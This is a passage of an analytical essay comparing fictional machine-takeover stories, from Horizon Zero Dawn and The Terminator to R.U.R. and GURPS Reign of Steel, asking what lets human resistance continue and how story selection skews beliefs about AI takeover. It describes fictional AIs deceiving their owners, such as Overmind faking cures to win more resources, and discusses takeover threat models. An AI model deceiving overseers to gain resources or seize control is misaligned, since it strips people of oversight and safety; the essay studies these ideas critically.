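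Operation Enduring Victory exists to delay the swarm while GAIA is being built. Military commanders, including the American general Aaron Herres, arm the world's civilians and send them to fight. The public is told that Zero Dawn is a secret superweapon and that holding out long enough will win the war. GamesRadar+'s *In this time of new beginnings* puts the number of civilian recruits in the millions and describes them as cannon fodder. Players never fight in this war, but learn about it from recordings and documents in the ruins.

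*Horizon Zero Dawn Operation Enduring Victory Explained* pieces together a rough timetable from those documents. The fighting lasts around two years. By the middle of 2065, the worst problems include falling oxygen and a shortage of drinking water. One document warns that if the decline continues, soldiers will need an oxygen supply to fight outdoors and civilians will have to move into sealed buildings. In late 2066, by this reckoning, Horus machines break through the stronghold at Wichita, and Herres tells Sobeck that they will reach his position in less than two days. By then, Zero Dawn is complete and ready to seal. These dates are second-hand and may be off by some months, but the war would still be short.

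The warning about oxygen explains why hiding doesn't work. Reese's people in *The Terminator* live on rats in tunnels, but they can go up at night and breathe. A bunker in *Horizon* has to supply its own air, water and food indefinitely, because the planet no longer produces them, while a machine the size of a hill tries to drill through the roof.

Herres admits the deception in a recorded statement for the people of the future. *Lies for the “Greater Good”*, an academic article about the game, examines how the story's governments and corporations justify it. Their case is strong, because the recruits would have died within months anyway, few would probably have enlisted to protect a laboratory, and without the delay there would have been no GAIA and no later humans.

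But the lie also took away people's last chance to decide how to spend the time they had left. It may not have been necessary, since the scientists of Zero Dawn knew the truth and kept working. Their example is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because they had a task only they could do and worked in a protected building. Asking someone to stand in front of a Horus for the sake of people who don't exist yet is much harder.

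Then everyone dies. The game's narrative director, John Gonzalez, wanted to make the apocalypse "as bad as it could be". Long afterwards, one of GAIA's component programs breaks the robots' codes and broadcasts the order to shut down. GAIA builds machines of its own to repair the soil, water and air, then grows new people and animals from frozen embryos. The new people were supposed to inherit APOLLO, a library of human knowledge, but Faro had wiped it, so they start again without science or history.

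In the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022), a few people turn out to have survived. Far Zenith, a group of the very rich, left Earth during the war on a starship, the *Odyssey*, and reported it destroyed. Some of them return a thousand years later with a copy of APOLLO, which Horizon Wiki's *Samina Ebadji* describes as unaffected by what happened to the copies on Earth. Humanity therefore did not quite go extinct if extinction means the death of every human. It did under the looser definition, because GAIA restored the species, which a handful of long-lived people on a ship could not have done.

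### A separate war, a thousand years later

In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, organised fighting ends with humanity's defeat, and no insurgency follows. The people the player meets descend from humans grown in GAIA's incubators, not from survivors of the war. They call the dead civilisation the Old Ones and have only myths about what happened to it. Notes for an official PlayStation podcast about the game describe Zero Dawn as giving the world another chance "years after extinction".

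The mistake is easy to make because people in the game fight enormous machines with bows and spears among ruined skyscrapers. But most of those machines belong to GAIA and were built to tend the planet, and they became dangerous only recently. About twenty years before the main plot, a signal of unknown origin turned GAIA's component programs into independent AIs. One of them was HADES, whose job was to wipe the Earth clean if GAIA failed to restore it, so that GAIA could try again. GAIA destroyed itself to keep HADES from taking control of its systems. Its last order was to clone Sobeck, and the clone is Aloy, the hero of the game.

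HADES now wants to wake the Faro swarm, which would destroy all life again. It relies on a human cult, the Eclipse, which revives old war robots for it because HADES has promised to help its members retake the city of Meridian. It also needs the Spire, a huge tower at Meridian, to broadcast the signal that would wake the swarm. Aloy brings rival tribes together to defend the city, fights her way to the tower, and stops HADES with a Master Override she recovered from the wreck of GAIA's main base. SF Encyclopedia's *Horizon Zero Dawn* notes that Sylens, the wanderer who has been helping Aloy, secretly traps HADES and carries it off, apparently to question it.

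Aloy wins under conditions that the soldiers of Enduring Victory never had. Her enemy, HADES, is in one place, depends on human followers, and has an override. It also doesn't hold power over the world yet, so fighting it is closer to trying to stop Skynet before the missiles launch than to resisting a takeover.

Aloy also kills several revived Faro robots, but this is weak evidence that the Old Ones could have done better. She meets the robots singly or in small groups, and the soldiers of the 2060s presumably destroyed a great many robots too. Those soldiers, however, faced Horus factories that kept replacing the losses, while Aloy never has to fight a swarm that is still growing.

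### The two stories on survival, fighting and winning

| | Does anyone survive? | Can they fight? | Do they win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Matrix* series | Yes, mostly as captives, with a small free population | Yes, until the machines destroy each Zion | No. They get a truce, which later collapses, and then a city shared with friendly machines |
| *Horizon*, the Faro war | Nobody on Earth, in the long run | Yes, but only before the defeat | No. GAIA shuts the swarm down after they are dead |
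| *Horizon*, the fight with HADES | Yes, because the defeat never comes | Yes, with allied tribes and captured machines | Yes |

The machines in both stories run partly on human bodies, but only those in The Matrix keep people alive as a supply. They grow people, feed them, keep their minds busy and tolerate some rebellion to protect the system. The Faro robots in Horizon Zero Dawn take whatever living matter is nearest and move on. A machine's need for people is therefore not enough to keep them alive, because the machine must also plan ahead and see that it will need them later. In this respect survivors would be better off facing an enemy with foresight, although the same foresight makes Zion's rebellion so easy to manage.

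The machines' permission also limits what the rebels can achieve. Zion's people can fight for a century, far longer than Enduring Victory lasts, but only up to the level the machines tolerate. In *Horizon*, neither the world's armies nor the machines hold back, and the armies are gone in about two years. Zion's longer survival is therefore not evidence that its resistance is stronger.

In *Horizon*, the Earth recovers partly because people fought, though none of the fighters lived to see it. This doesn't break the rule that the dead can't win by fighting, because GAIA restores the planet. The soldiers contributed before the defeat, and they aimed only to delay the swarm until others had finished GAIA. By the reported timetable, the margin at the end was less than two days. If Wichita had fallen a few weeks sooner, GAIA might never have started work, and the Earth would have stayed bare.

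## Other stories compared by what keeps the humans fighting

In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), an artilleryman plans a long underground resistance to Martians who have already won. The Martians fight from tall walking machines and crush the British army within days. The narrator, who knew the artilleryman earlier in the war, meets him again in the ruins of south-west London and finds that he has lost all hope of a military victory. "It never was a war," the man tells him, "any more than there's war between man and ants."

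The artilleryman expects the Martians to finish smashing guns, ships and railways, and then to catch people systematically and keep them in cages for food. He thinks many captives will be content, and that the Martians will train a few of them to hunt the rest. He means to gather a band of fit, obedient people in London's drains and railway tunnels. They would rescue science books from the British Museum, send out spies, and steal nothing, so that the Martians take them for harmless vermin. Once they have learned enough, they would capture some fighting-machines and use the Heat-Ray against the Martians.

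This plan for resistance is more careful than anything Kyle Reese describes. It puts survival first, learning second and fighting last. Its weakness is that the hiding place is safe only while the Martians ignore the people in it, and the Martians would presumably stop ignoring them once the humans stole a machine.

But in a week the man has dug barely ten yards of tunnel towards a drain he could enter through a manhole. The narrator could have dug as much in a day. After a morning's work the man stops for champagne, cigars and cards. The narrator leaves in disgust, and soon afterwards finds the Martians dead of bacterial disease.

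Wells ridicules the artilleryman more than his reasoning, which the narrator cannot answer. The Martians die before anyone can test his plan to live in the drains. Many later writers have told stories in which people carry out the kind of plan he only daydreams about.

Čapek's characters have a similar dream in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. Robots, which outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, surround the island factory that makes them. The managers hope to trade the secret of robot manufacture for a ship, and one of them imagines the ship as a refuge from which "in a few hundred years we could conquer the world again". Helena, the general manager's wife, then admits that she has burnt the only two copies of the secret. An electrified railing kills five robots and the manager who goes out to offer them half a billion in cash. The siege ends when the robots take the power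 station.

### Eight stories side by side

The table compares *R.U.R.* with seven later works.

| Work | How the defeat happened | Why any humans remain | How long they fight | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (play, 1920) | Robot workers and soldiers seize weapons, ships and communications, and kill everyone they find | The robots spare one builder because he works with his hands | A few hours at the factory | The last man watches two robots fall in love and sends them off as a new Adam and Eve |
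| *The Humanoids* (Jack Williamson, novel, 1949) | Robots that must protect people take over all work and forbid all risk | Keeping people safe is the robots' purpose | A small band makes one campaign | The robots win and alter the hero's mind, leaving him content |
| The *Colossus* novels (D. F. Jones, 1966 to 1977) | Two defence computers join forces and threaten the world with its own missiles | Colossus wants to rule people and prevent war | A failed plot in the first book, then a secret society in the second | Martians help people disable Colossus, then come for Earth's oxygen |
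| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (Harlan Ellison, short story, 1967) | A war computer, AM, absorbs its rivals and kills nearly everyone | AM keeps five people alive to torture them | They never fight AM as a group | One man kills the others out of mercy, and AM makes him helpless |
| *GURPS Reign of Steel* (role-playing game book, 1997) | AIs spread plagues, then attack the survivors | The AIs disagree about what to do with people | About ten years after the defeat, and still going | The players decide |
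| *Battlestar Galactica* (television, from 2003) | Robots called Cylons get through the defence network and bomb twelve planets | Some people are aboard ships that escape | About four years | Rebel Cylons help people beat the rest, and the fleet settles on a new planet |
| *Robopocalypse* (Daniel H. Wilson, novel, 2011) | An AI, Archos, turns cars, aircraft and household robots on people | Some hide where robots travel badly, and Archos puts millions in camps | More than two years | Freed robots and human soldiers destroy Archos |
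| *Nier: Automata* (video game, 2017) | Humanity dies out before the alien machines in the story arrive | Nobody remains | Androids fight on humanity's behalf for thousands of years | Humanity stays extinct, and the androids' army collapses |

In *Nier: Automata*, humans are extinct, but androids fight for millennia because they believe the last humans live on the Moon. Their commanders invented these survivors to give the androids a reason to go on. The machines fighting the androids also hold back from winning, because their purpose is to defeat an enemy and they would lose that purpose if they destroyed the last android.

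### What lets the fighting go on

One way to find out what a fictional resistance depends on is to ask which fact the writer would have to change to end it. The answers for these works fall into five groups:

- The machines need people. Several AIs in *Reign of Steel* use slave labour in their factories.
- The machines have limited reach. The fleet in *Battlestar Galactica* can jump away through space, and survivors in *Robopocalypse* wreck roads and buildings to slow the robots down.
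- The machines are divided among themselves. The Cylons fight a civil war, and the losing side joins the humans.
- The machines choose to keep people although they could manage without them. Colossus wants subjects, the humanoids want people to look after, and AM wants victims.
- The humans receive outside help or have special knowledge. The Martians in the second *Colossus* novel supply a way to disable the computer.

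In *The Terminator*, humans can keep fighting because Skynet has limited reach and must find people before it can kill them, and because John Connor has knowledge of the future. In *The Matrix*, the machines use people for energy and choose to tolerate a few rebels. In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, none of these conditions holds against the Faro swarm, and everyone on Earth dies. But Aloy later beats HADES because she has found an override.

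In these stories, some people survive because the machine needs them or likes having them around, but they live where it can watch them. Fighters find sanctuary where the machine's reach is limited. When people win, it is mostly because the machines are divided or people have outside help, and in all eight works nobody beats the machines alone. Whether any of these conditions would hold against a real AI is a separate question.

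The robots of *R.U.R.* are as short-sighted as the Faro swarm. They cannot reproduce, yet they kill everyone who might have rebuilt the manufacturing process. A year later they beg Alquist, the builder they spared, for a formula he never knew. Eight million robots have died in that year, and the rest expect to die out within twenty years.

*Robopocalypse* combines nearly all of the conditions. After the first attack, the AI Archos jams satellite communications, and for many months the survivors fight in small groups that cannot talk to one another. Members of the Osage Nation capture walking robots and reprogram them. An English teenager then destroys the British Telecom Tower, which stops the jamming and lets the groups plan together. In Japan, an old repairman frees his robot companion from Archos's control, and she broadcasts a signal that frees other robots.

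When the human soldiers approach Archos's bunker in Alaska, parasites that take over dead bodies pin them down. The freed robots are immune and go in without the soldiers. Mathilda Perez advises the robots by radio. She is ten, and the machines replaced her eyes with implants that let her see inside robots.

The human victory therefore depends on several mistakes by Archos. It lets its jamming depend on a single tower, gives a prisoner the means to read its machines, and keeps itself in one bunker beside an antenna that its armies can't work without. The human army would also have been stuck outside without the freed robots.

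In *Battlestar Galactica*, the Cylons' limited reach helps the humans survive, but only up to a point. About 50,000 people escape the first attack, protected by an old warship whose computers were never networked. When most of them settle on a planet, the Cylons find it and occupy it. The settlers fight back for about four months, partly with suicide bombs, but they don't drive the Cylons out. They get away because the warships that had escaped come back for them, and they beat the Cylons only after a Cylon civil war brings some of the enemy to their side.

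The Polish role-playing game *Neuroshima* (2003) relies more on geography to keep the humans fighting. Its AI, Moloch, is a network of military computers and automated factories that covers the northern United States, while two or three million people live to the south. New York sends soldiers against it, and a mobile settlement of scientists destroys machines and steals their technology, but Moloch keeps advancing.

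The person running the game chooses among four moods. In "steel", the war is hard but people can win it. In "mercury", it is already over and the survivors haven't realised they are dead. Both moods use the same machines and map, so the setting alone doesn't determine whether resistance has a point.

### Divided machines in *Reign of Steel*

People can also try to create divisions among machines. Domin, the general manager in *R.U.R.*, thinks the robot revolt has failed and plans to replace his universal robots with "National Robots" of different colours and languages. With some encouragement from people, he expects, "every Robot will hate every other Robot of a different factory mark". He announces this minutes before he learns that the robots have ordered the death of all mankind. The existing robots were built alike and have already organised across borders.

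*Reign of Steel*, which David Pulver wrote for the GURPS role-playing system, has the division that Domin wanted, although no human arranged it. In 2031, a supercomputer at a biotechnology firm in Manila becomes self-aware and concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years. It decides to hasten and control that destruction so that it can survive. Calling itself Overmind, it wakes about a dozen other supercomputers, and together they design plagues. They also "discover" cures for some of the milder plagues so that their owners will trust them with more resources.

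As workers and soldiers die, people build automated factories and weapons to replace them. In doing so, they give Overmind's side the industry that Skynet lacks at the start. By the winter of 2033, two-thirds of humanity is dead. The AIs attack openly the following spring, and by about 2037 some 40 million people are left, with only scattered guerrillas still fighting.

The AIs then disagree about whether to exterminate or enslave the survivors and how to use the world's resources. To avoid a war among themselves, they sign the Manila Protocols, a treaty that divides the Earth, its orbit and the Moon into 18 zones, each controlled by one AI. The game opens in 2047, sixteen years after Overmind woke and about ten years after the war with humanity.

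Each zone is named after the city where its AI is based, and the AIs treat people very differently. Those in Berlin, Manila, Mexico City and Zaire want all humans dead. Five others, including Beijing and Paris, use people as slaves, and Tel Aviv's AI uses robots dressed as angels to persuade its slaves that suffering is a test of faith. Moscow employs human agents to help it collect the contents of libraries and museums. London ignores people who stay away from its sites, so an organised human nation survives in the British Isles. Another survives in the eastern United States, where citizens believe they are resisting the machines with the help of a tame supercomputer, but the other AIs count the country as one of the zones and call it Zone Washington.

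The divisions help people because some zones are far safer than others, and because rival AIs secretly help resistance groups to hurt one another. In Tokyo's zone, four lesser AIs have rebelled against their maker and work with the human fighters. Tokyo's AI has to hide this because the treaty forbids making new AIs. Zaire's AI destroyed its own backup and keeps the location of its one remaining computer secret. A resistance group that learned either secret could trade it to the neighbouring AIs.

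The AIs' agreements may also protect people by accident. In 2042, Brisbane's AI devastates New Zealand in an experiment with molecule-sized machines, and the AIs extend their treaty to ban activities that might spill across borders. Manila's AI still develops diseases and sells them cheaply to other zones, but a plague that spread freely would presumably break the treaty and kill other AIs' slaves. This explains why the victors don't kill the remaining humans with a disease better than Cameron does, although some of the AIs signed the new rules only grudgingly.

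The killing has slowed considerably, judging by the population figures. The number of people falls from 40 million in 2037 to 31 million in 2047, a loss of about 2.5% a year after counting births. At that rate it would take roughly 340 years to fall below 5,000. Many of the survivors live in the London and Washington zones, so the zones that hunt people must be emptying faster than the average.

None of this gives people much control over their future. The AIs made peace when war looked too damaging, and they could settle their remaining disputes the same way. An AI that arms rebels against a rival has no reason to continue once it has got what it wants. Even VIRUS, the organisation that helps the resistance groups cooperate, may be a front for one of the AIs. By the definition used here this is a decisive takeover, because no human group can dislodge the machines as a whole. A group might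 still help to bring down one AI, but another AI would most likely benefit.

### Stories in which nobody can fight back

In Williamson's short story "With Folded Hands" (1947), the first appearance of his humanoids, the robots obey a directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take away anything that could injure anyone, including most work and hobbies. Their inventor, Sledge, tries to destroy the distant machine that controls them. He fails, and the robots operate on his brain, which leaves him grateful to them. The main character can then do nothing but sit with folded hands and pretend to be happy.

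In the first *Colossus* novel (1966), the computer defeats its creators' plot much as it does in the film. Many people are alive and many hate its rule, but they have nowhere to talk without Colossus hearing them.

Ellison's AM is the cruellest of these machines. It has kept five people alive and half-starved for 109 years, and it prevents them from killing themselves. In an ice cave, the narrator, Ted, realises that AM can't stop them from killing one another. He and Ellen, another of the five, kill the other three with icicles, and then he kills her. AM cannot revive them, so it loses all but one of its victims. The killings aren't organised resistance, though, and Ted can't escape the same way, because AM turns him into a soft, slow creature that can't harm itself.

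All three machines want people alive, which may be why their victims have so little chance of fighting back. A machine that protects, rules or torments people has to know where they are and what they are doing. Skynet wants everyone dead and loses track of those it fails to kill. People are usually more likely to survive a machine that has a use for them, but they may find it harder to resist.

### Whether these stories are rarer or only less famous

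There doesn't seem to be a published count of machine-takeover stories with and without resistance. General accounts of the genre describe a drawn-out war as typical but give no numbers. The eight works in the table were chosen for variety, so they don't show how common resistance is either.

A count of stories with effective resistance would depend on whether it included sequels and adaptations, because all three stories without it gained some when their authors returned to them. Williamson followed his story with *The Humanoids*, partly at his editor's suggestion, and gave its rebels psychic powers. Jones added a secret society and the Martians. Ellison co-wrote a 1995 computer game based on his story, in which the player can defeat AM with help from remnants of the Russian and Chinese computers that AM had absorbed.

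Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that hopelessness works better in a short story or novel than in a longer work. If so, stories without resistance will tend to be short stories or single novels, which are less widely known than film series or games. They are not obscure within science fiction, though. Ellison's story won the Hugo Award, one of the field's main prizes, in 1968.

They also look rare because many fall outside the post-defeat setting. In Arthur C. Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), the world's telephone network becomes conscious and takes control of military systems. The story ends when the characters decide to shut down its satellites and find that it is too late. If a machine kills everyone, a writer continuing the story needs non-human characters, such as the androids of *Nier: Automata* or the rag dolls of the animated film *9* (2009). So a list of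 stories about human survivors leaves out the most complete defeats.

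## Why makers keep the defeat offstage, and what audiences take from it

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) surveys the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects. In it, he asks readers when they last saw a film about humankind suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. He thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes beating back an army of monsters or robots, but that films about it are rare because audiences wouldn't enjoy them much.

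### Good-story bias

Bostrom supposes that people judge which futures are realistic partly by the films they have seen and the novels they have read, since much of what they hear about the future is fiction. If so, futures that make good stories will seem more likely because they are familiar. Bostrom suggests that anyone who thinks they have this bias may want to raise their confidence in boring futures and lower it in dramatic ones. That would shift probability toward the disasters that are hardest to make into good stories, and it might also raise their estimate of the total probability of disaster.

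A boring future in this sense can still be horrifying. One disaster on Bostrom's list is a badly programmed superintelligence that, when asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine doesn't hate anybody or go to war. A film about it could show someone asking the question, but soon no characters would be left alive.

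Post-defeat stories partly match Bostrom's view, because the machines win the first war. But the writers leave enough people alive to fight a second. If the bias exists, it should affect beliefs about the second war more than beliefs about the first.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that this bias exists, and he calls the evidence on how people estimate risk ambiguous. About three-quarters of motorists think they are safer than the typical driver, and almost half of the sociologists in one survey expected to become one of the top ten in their field. But another study suggested that the public estimates risks more or less rationally. Bostrom adds that even firm evidence of bias about personal risks should be applied to extinction with caution.

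His bibliography also contains a partial counterexample, Nevil Shute's bestselling novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which fallout from a nuclear war kills everyone on Earth. The fallout takes months to reach the last people, in southern Australia, so Shute has time to show how they spend the wait. Readers will evidently accept total extinction if it is slow enough for a story to follow characters through it, which suggests that the bias is mainly against sudden endings.

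### What selection does to the sample

This kind of selection could strongly distort the picture. Suppose, as an invented example, that writers think up 1,000 futures with hostile machines, and that a long human fight is much more likely than a quick defeat to become a well-known story.

| | Long human fight | Quick, total defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that writers have | 100 | 900 |
| Chance that an idea becomes a well-known story | 20% | 1% |
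| Well-known stories | 20 | 9 |

In this example, long fights make up 10% of the ideas but about 69% of the famous stories, because an idea with a long fight is 20 times as likely to become a famous story as one without. In general, the odds of a long fight among famous stories equal the odds among ideas multiplied by this ratio. Someone who knew the ratio could divide the odds among famous stories by it and recover the original 10%.

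Nobody knows the ratio, though, and dividing by it would show only what writers had imagined. Pollsters who reach too many old people can correct for age because they still question real voters. Novelists don't sample real futures, so adjusting the list of stories can't show how likely a long fight would be after a real takeover.

This limits what Bostrom's correction can do. It should remove whatever confidence in a human fightback people have picked up from films, and leave their other evidence in place. Someone who has never seen a film about robots does not need the correction. It would also be a mistake to treat a future as likely *because* it is boring.

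Selection can also happen at several stages. A writer may drop an idea, a studio may turn down a script, audiences may forget a film, or a publisher may ask for a sequel, which needs living characters. Makers' own accounts are the best evidence about the first two stages, and for machine-war stories the fullest come from James Cameron.

### What Cameron says about the money

For forty years, Cameron has said he kept the future war out of sight because he couldn't afford to show it. In Digital Camera World's *This is how James Cameron used a light meter*, he says that he and his producer, Gale Anne Hurd, thought of *The Terminator* as a low-budget slasher movie and believed they could afford to make it if they kept the "greater backstory, well over the horizon of the present-day events".

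Accounts put the budget of *The Terminator* at $6 million to $6.5 million. According to Perlman, in *The low-budget hit that made name for Cameron*, the film's backers had been very reluctant to go above $4 million, and *Ghostbusters*, released the same year, spent $5.8 million on special effects alone. Cameron told Perlman that he chose a time-travel plot because he knew the film "would have to rely heavily on contemporary locations". For the few minutes set in 2029, the effects team filmed model tanks with a camera hung from bungee cords, and the actors worked in an old steel plant.

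When the film came out, Cameron explained the method in an interview with *Starlog* (Cleaver, 1984, *James Cameron*). He advised writers who want a castle in their script to show it once from outside with a painted shot, then play the rest of the scene indoors on two sets. Sending the characters through 14 rooms and out onto the roof would cost four times as much and probably add nothing dramatically.

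Cameron treated the war with Skynet much like the castle. Audiences glimpse it, and Reese tells them the rest. Cameron later said the part of Reese had 20 pages of rapid explanation, which was one reason he didn't want Arnold Schwarzenegger to play it.

The cost may also explain why humanity wins. Cameron began with an image from a fever dream, a chrome skeleton coming out of a fire, and told Perlman that "it was all worked out backwards from that scene". He couldn't afford to show the world the robot came from, so he had to bring it to Los Angeles. According to the entertainment site Cheat Sheet, he also considered having it come from space. Once the robot comes from the future, it needs a reason for the trip, and killing the mother of the man who will defeat Skynet is a very good one. If Skynet had been winning, it would not have needed to send anything.

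This reconstruction goes a little beyond what Cameron has said, since he describes the story as something that "all sort of evolved", but it fits the documents. His July 1982 treatment opens at night in a Los Angeles schoolyard, under the words "The Present", while the finished film opens in the ruins of 2029. If the reconstruction is right, Cameron included the human victory in 2029 to set up a chase in 1984, and didn't arrive at it by thinking about how a war with machines would go.

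But money can't be the whole explanation. Cameron's fee for *Terminator 2* was $6 million, about what the whole first film had cost, and he still limited the future war to a few minutes at the start. *James Cameron*, Hewitt's long interview for *Empire* on the first film's fortieth anniversary, gives a dramatic reason. Cameron says the series is about powerless people fighting for their lives while the existing power structures refuse to help. In the first two films these are the police, the psychiatrists and the military, and he thinks later films missed this part of the appeal. Sarah Connor in a locked ward fits his description better than her son commanding an army in 2029.

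Cameron also had a moral in mind, and told Cleaver that the film was about how ordinary people's actions might affect the future. For the moral to work, the war has to be terrible and preventable, but it doesn't much matter how the survivors supply themselves. Cameron was not trying to reassure anyone either. In BFI's *The Terminator came to me in a dream*, he recalls that in the early 1980s he thought a global nuclear exchange "very possible, even likely, given enough time", and that the people around him seemed delusional for ignoring it.

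Cameron has recently had a different difficulty with a new *Terminator* story. He told CNN that he had been unable to get far with it because "I don't know what to say that won't be overtaken by real events" (Express Tribune, 2025). By December 2025 he had a stack of notes about three inches thick. Gizmodo's *James Cameron Wants a New 'Terminator,' But Reality Is Making It Difficult* reports that he said he would never again be as prescient as he was in 1984 and hoped to protect the new story by setting it a couple of years ahead. *Hasta La Vista, Baby! Radar Reveals the Secrets Behind 'Terminator 2'* (2026), from the celebrity news site RadarOnline, quotes him as wanting a broader treatment of "the idea of a time war and superintelligence".

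In these remarks he worries about the next few years of real AI and doesn't discuss how anyone would survive a superintelligence. He also doesn't say in any of these interviews that he considered a story of instant extinction and rejected it as dull. His testimony is strong evidence that cost and drama shaped the war, but only indirect evidence for Bostrom's specific claim.

### Editors, game designers and the catastrophe as a beginning

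Editors can push a story the same way. John W. Campbell, who edited Jack Williamson's sequel to "With Folded Hands" at *Astounding Science Fiction*, was enthusiastic about psychic powers and encouraged Williamson to use them. The powers give the humans in the sequel a way to fight, but they do not win.

When John Gonzalez joined Guerrilla Games as the lead writer of *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the studio had already settled on a world where tribal hunters with bows face machines that look like animals. The writers then needed a past that could have produced it. A complete extinction a thousand years earlier works very well because it explains the ruins and the lost knowledge and leaves the player free to fight a different war. GAIA makes new people for the plot, so Guerrilla could make the defeat in its backstory total, which Cameron could not.

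The literary scholar Gary K. Wolfe described the pattern behind many such stories in his essay "The Remaking of Zero" (1983). He observed that stories about the end of the world seldom end it. The catastrophe clears away the old society, and the story is about what people build in the space. He divided the typical plot into five stages:

1. People experience or discover the catastrophe.
2. They travel through the wasteland it has left.
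3. They settle and found a new community.
4. The wilderness returns as an enemy.
5. A final battle or struggle decides which values will prevail in the new world.

A writer who follows this pattern needs a catastrophe at the start to create the wasteland that the characters cross. Some people must survive it, because the next four stages all involve people and the last stage is a fight. Reese's account of the future includes most of these stages, from a childhood in the ruins to Connor's army smashing the defence grid.

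The pattern suits plagues and nuclear wars because these are over by the second stage. The virus has no one left to infect, or the missiles have all landed, and the survivors can found a village. A hostile machine is still there in the third stage, with the same weapons that beat the world's armies, and it can see a new village. In a machine story, Wolfe's later stages therefore need the special conditions that keep fictional resistances going.

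### What audiences take from the stories

The clearest public signs of the *Terminator* films' influence concern the robots. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collected examples from American defence officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the robots made faster decisions, even bad ones.

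Both men were talking about weapons that a rival government might own. In the films, no government commands the Terminators, and the human resistance beats them. The officials borrowed the robot soldier but left out the takeover and the resistance. Reynolds worries that such talk encourages an arms race, because no side wants to be without Terminators, and that it distracts from duller military uses of AI such as sorting data and choosing targets. He shows what officials said, but it is much harder to show that the films changed their decisions.

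In a survey experiment published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested how films affect the American public's attitudes to autonomous weapons, often called "killer robots". Respondents who had seen more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. The heaviest viewers were even more opposed when they were reminded of science fiction before being asked their opinion.

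The second result is the stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers controlled who got the reminder. The link between watching and opposing could have other explanations. For example, people who already distrust military robots may enjoy films in which robots are the villains. But a reminder only makes an existing attitude more prominent, and the study doesn't show that watching a film would create one. The study also concerns a policy governments could adopt today, not what would happen after a machine victory.

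Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue more broadly, though without survey data, that some dangers have charisma. They take the term from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders whose followers treat them as having superhuman powers. They compare these dangers to endangered animals. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and hardly at all about the sandy blind mole-rat, which is also endangered. In their view, Skynet attracts concern as the tiger does, while climate change is neglected like the mole-rat.

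Agar and Vilaça draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more worry about one danger usually leaves less for others. Worry can rise for what they call intrinsic reasons, meaning new evidence about the danger, or for extrinsic ones, such as a well-made film. Their example is the television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus infects most of humanity. The real fungus belongs to a group that doesn't infect mammals. A paper documenting infections in mice would be a good reason to worry more, unlike a second season of good acting.

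Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities are an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence. They suspect that some of the remaining worry comes from Skynet, and conclude that people risk worrying too much. But they acknowledge that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can show that films are a bad reason to worry, but not that people worry too much overall.

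Their argument about launch codes has a similar gap. They point out that America's nuclear codes are very unlikely to be on Reddit, Wikipedia or any other page that OpenAI collected to train its models. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that a chatbot could repeat Skynet's first move, but it doesn't apply to an AI that gains power some other way.

Bostrom thinks stories may make people underestimate the danger of extinction. Agar and Vilaça start from nearly the same premise but think stories make people overestimate one form of that danger. Both views could be right, because in *The Terminator* a machine attacks, and people fight back and win. Someone who came to expect both the attack and the victory would worry too much about the attack and too little about the outcome.

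Agar and Vilaça mention the second claim only in passing, remarking that people would rather think about which weapons might work against a T-800 than about when a lockdown would be a sensible response to a disease. That sounds right, but they don't test it. Neither they nor Young and Carpenter measured whether people believe that survivors could defeat machines after a takeover, so the idea that films make the public overconfident about resistance still depends on Bostrom's reasoning.

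Researchers could measure this fairly easily by asking people how likely an AI takeover is and, separately, how likely survivors would be to reverse one. They could show half of the participants a film about a human resistance first and compare the two groups' answers. If Bostrom is right, the film should make people think a reversal is more likely, whether or not it changes how likely they think a takeover is.

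### The case for fiction

The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has argued that the kind of imagination people use in science fiction is important for understanding how wide the range of possible futures is. It helps forecasters, who can't assign a probability to a future nobody has thought of.

Agar and Vilaça largely agree, despite their complaint. They say "we need the Terminator and Star Wars" and object only to the share of attention these stories get. They propose what they call imagination insurance, in which humanity would list its possible disasters the way a holiday insurer lists everything that might go wrong, from lost luggage to kidnapping, before setting a price. They think the list should draw on people outside Hollywood's influence. Agar recalls that people in Tonga, which he visited in 2019, discussed their future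 in a way that was entirely unfamiliar to him.

Reynolds makes the smaller concession that invented scenarios can help military analysts break out of fixed habits of thought. Cameron gave his own defence to Cleaver in 1984. He said that if a writer tells a story about a landlord and a Latino tenant, some readers will take sides before they have understood it, but a story about an oppressed minority on another world lets readers on both sides consider the question without getting upset.

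Famous stories are a biased sample, so we can't judge whether a real AI would have a weak point by counting the films in which rebels find one. But an idea's popularity with screenwriters doesn't make it false either.

Selecting for good stories also leaves out the dull ways in which people might do well. A family on a remote island might live through an AI takeover because no machine ever has a reason to go there, but a film about them would be as hard to sell as one about Bostrom's sudden extinction. So would a film about machines that slowly fail because nobody maintains them, or about people who regain some control through decades of tedious bargaining. Applying Bostrom's correction consistently would mean giving more weight to both these futures and the sudden defeats, and it isn't obvious how the two adjustments would balance.

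Some fictional mechanisms are easy to investigate. A real AI might need human workers when it took over, as the robots of *R.U.R.* do. That would depend on how far people had automated mines, power stations and chip factories by then. Engineers and economists can study this without relying on fiction, although a film may have prompted the question.

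## The argument that a decisive takeover leaves no war to fight

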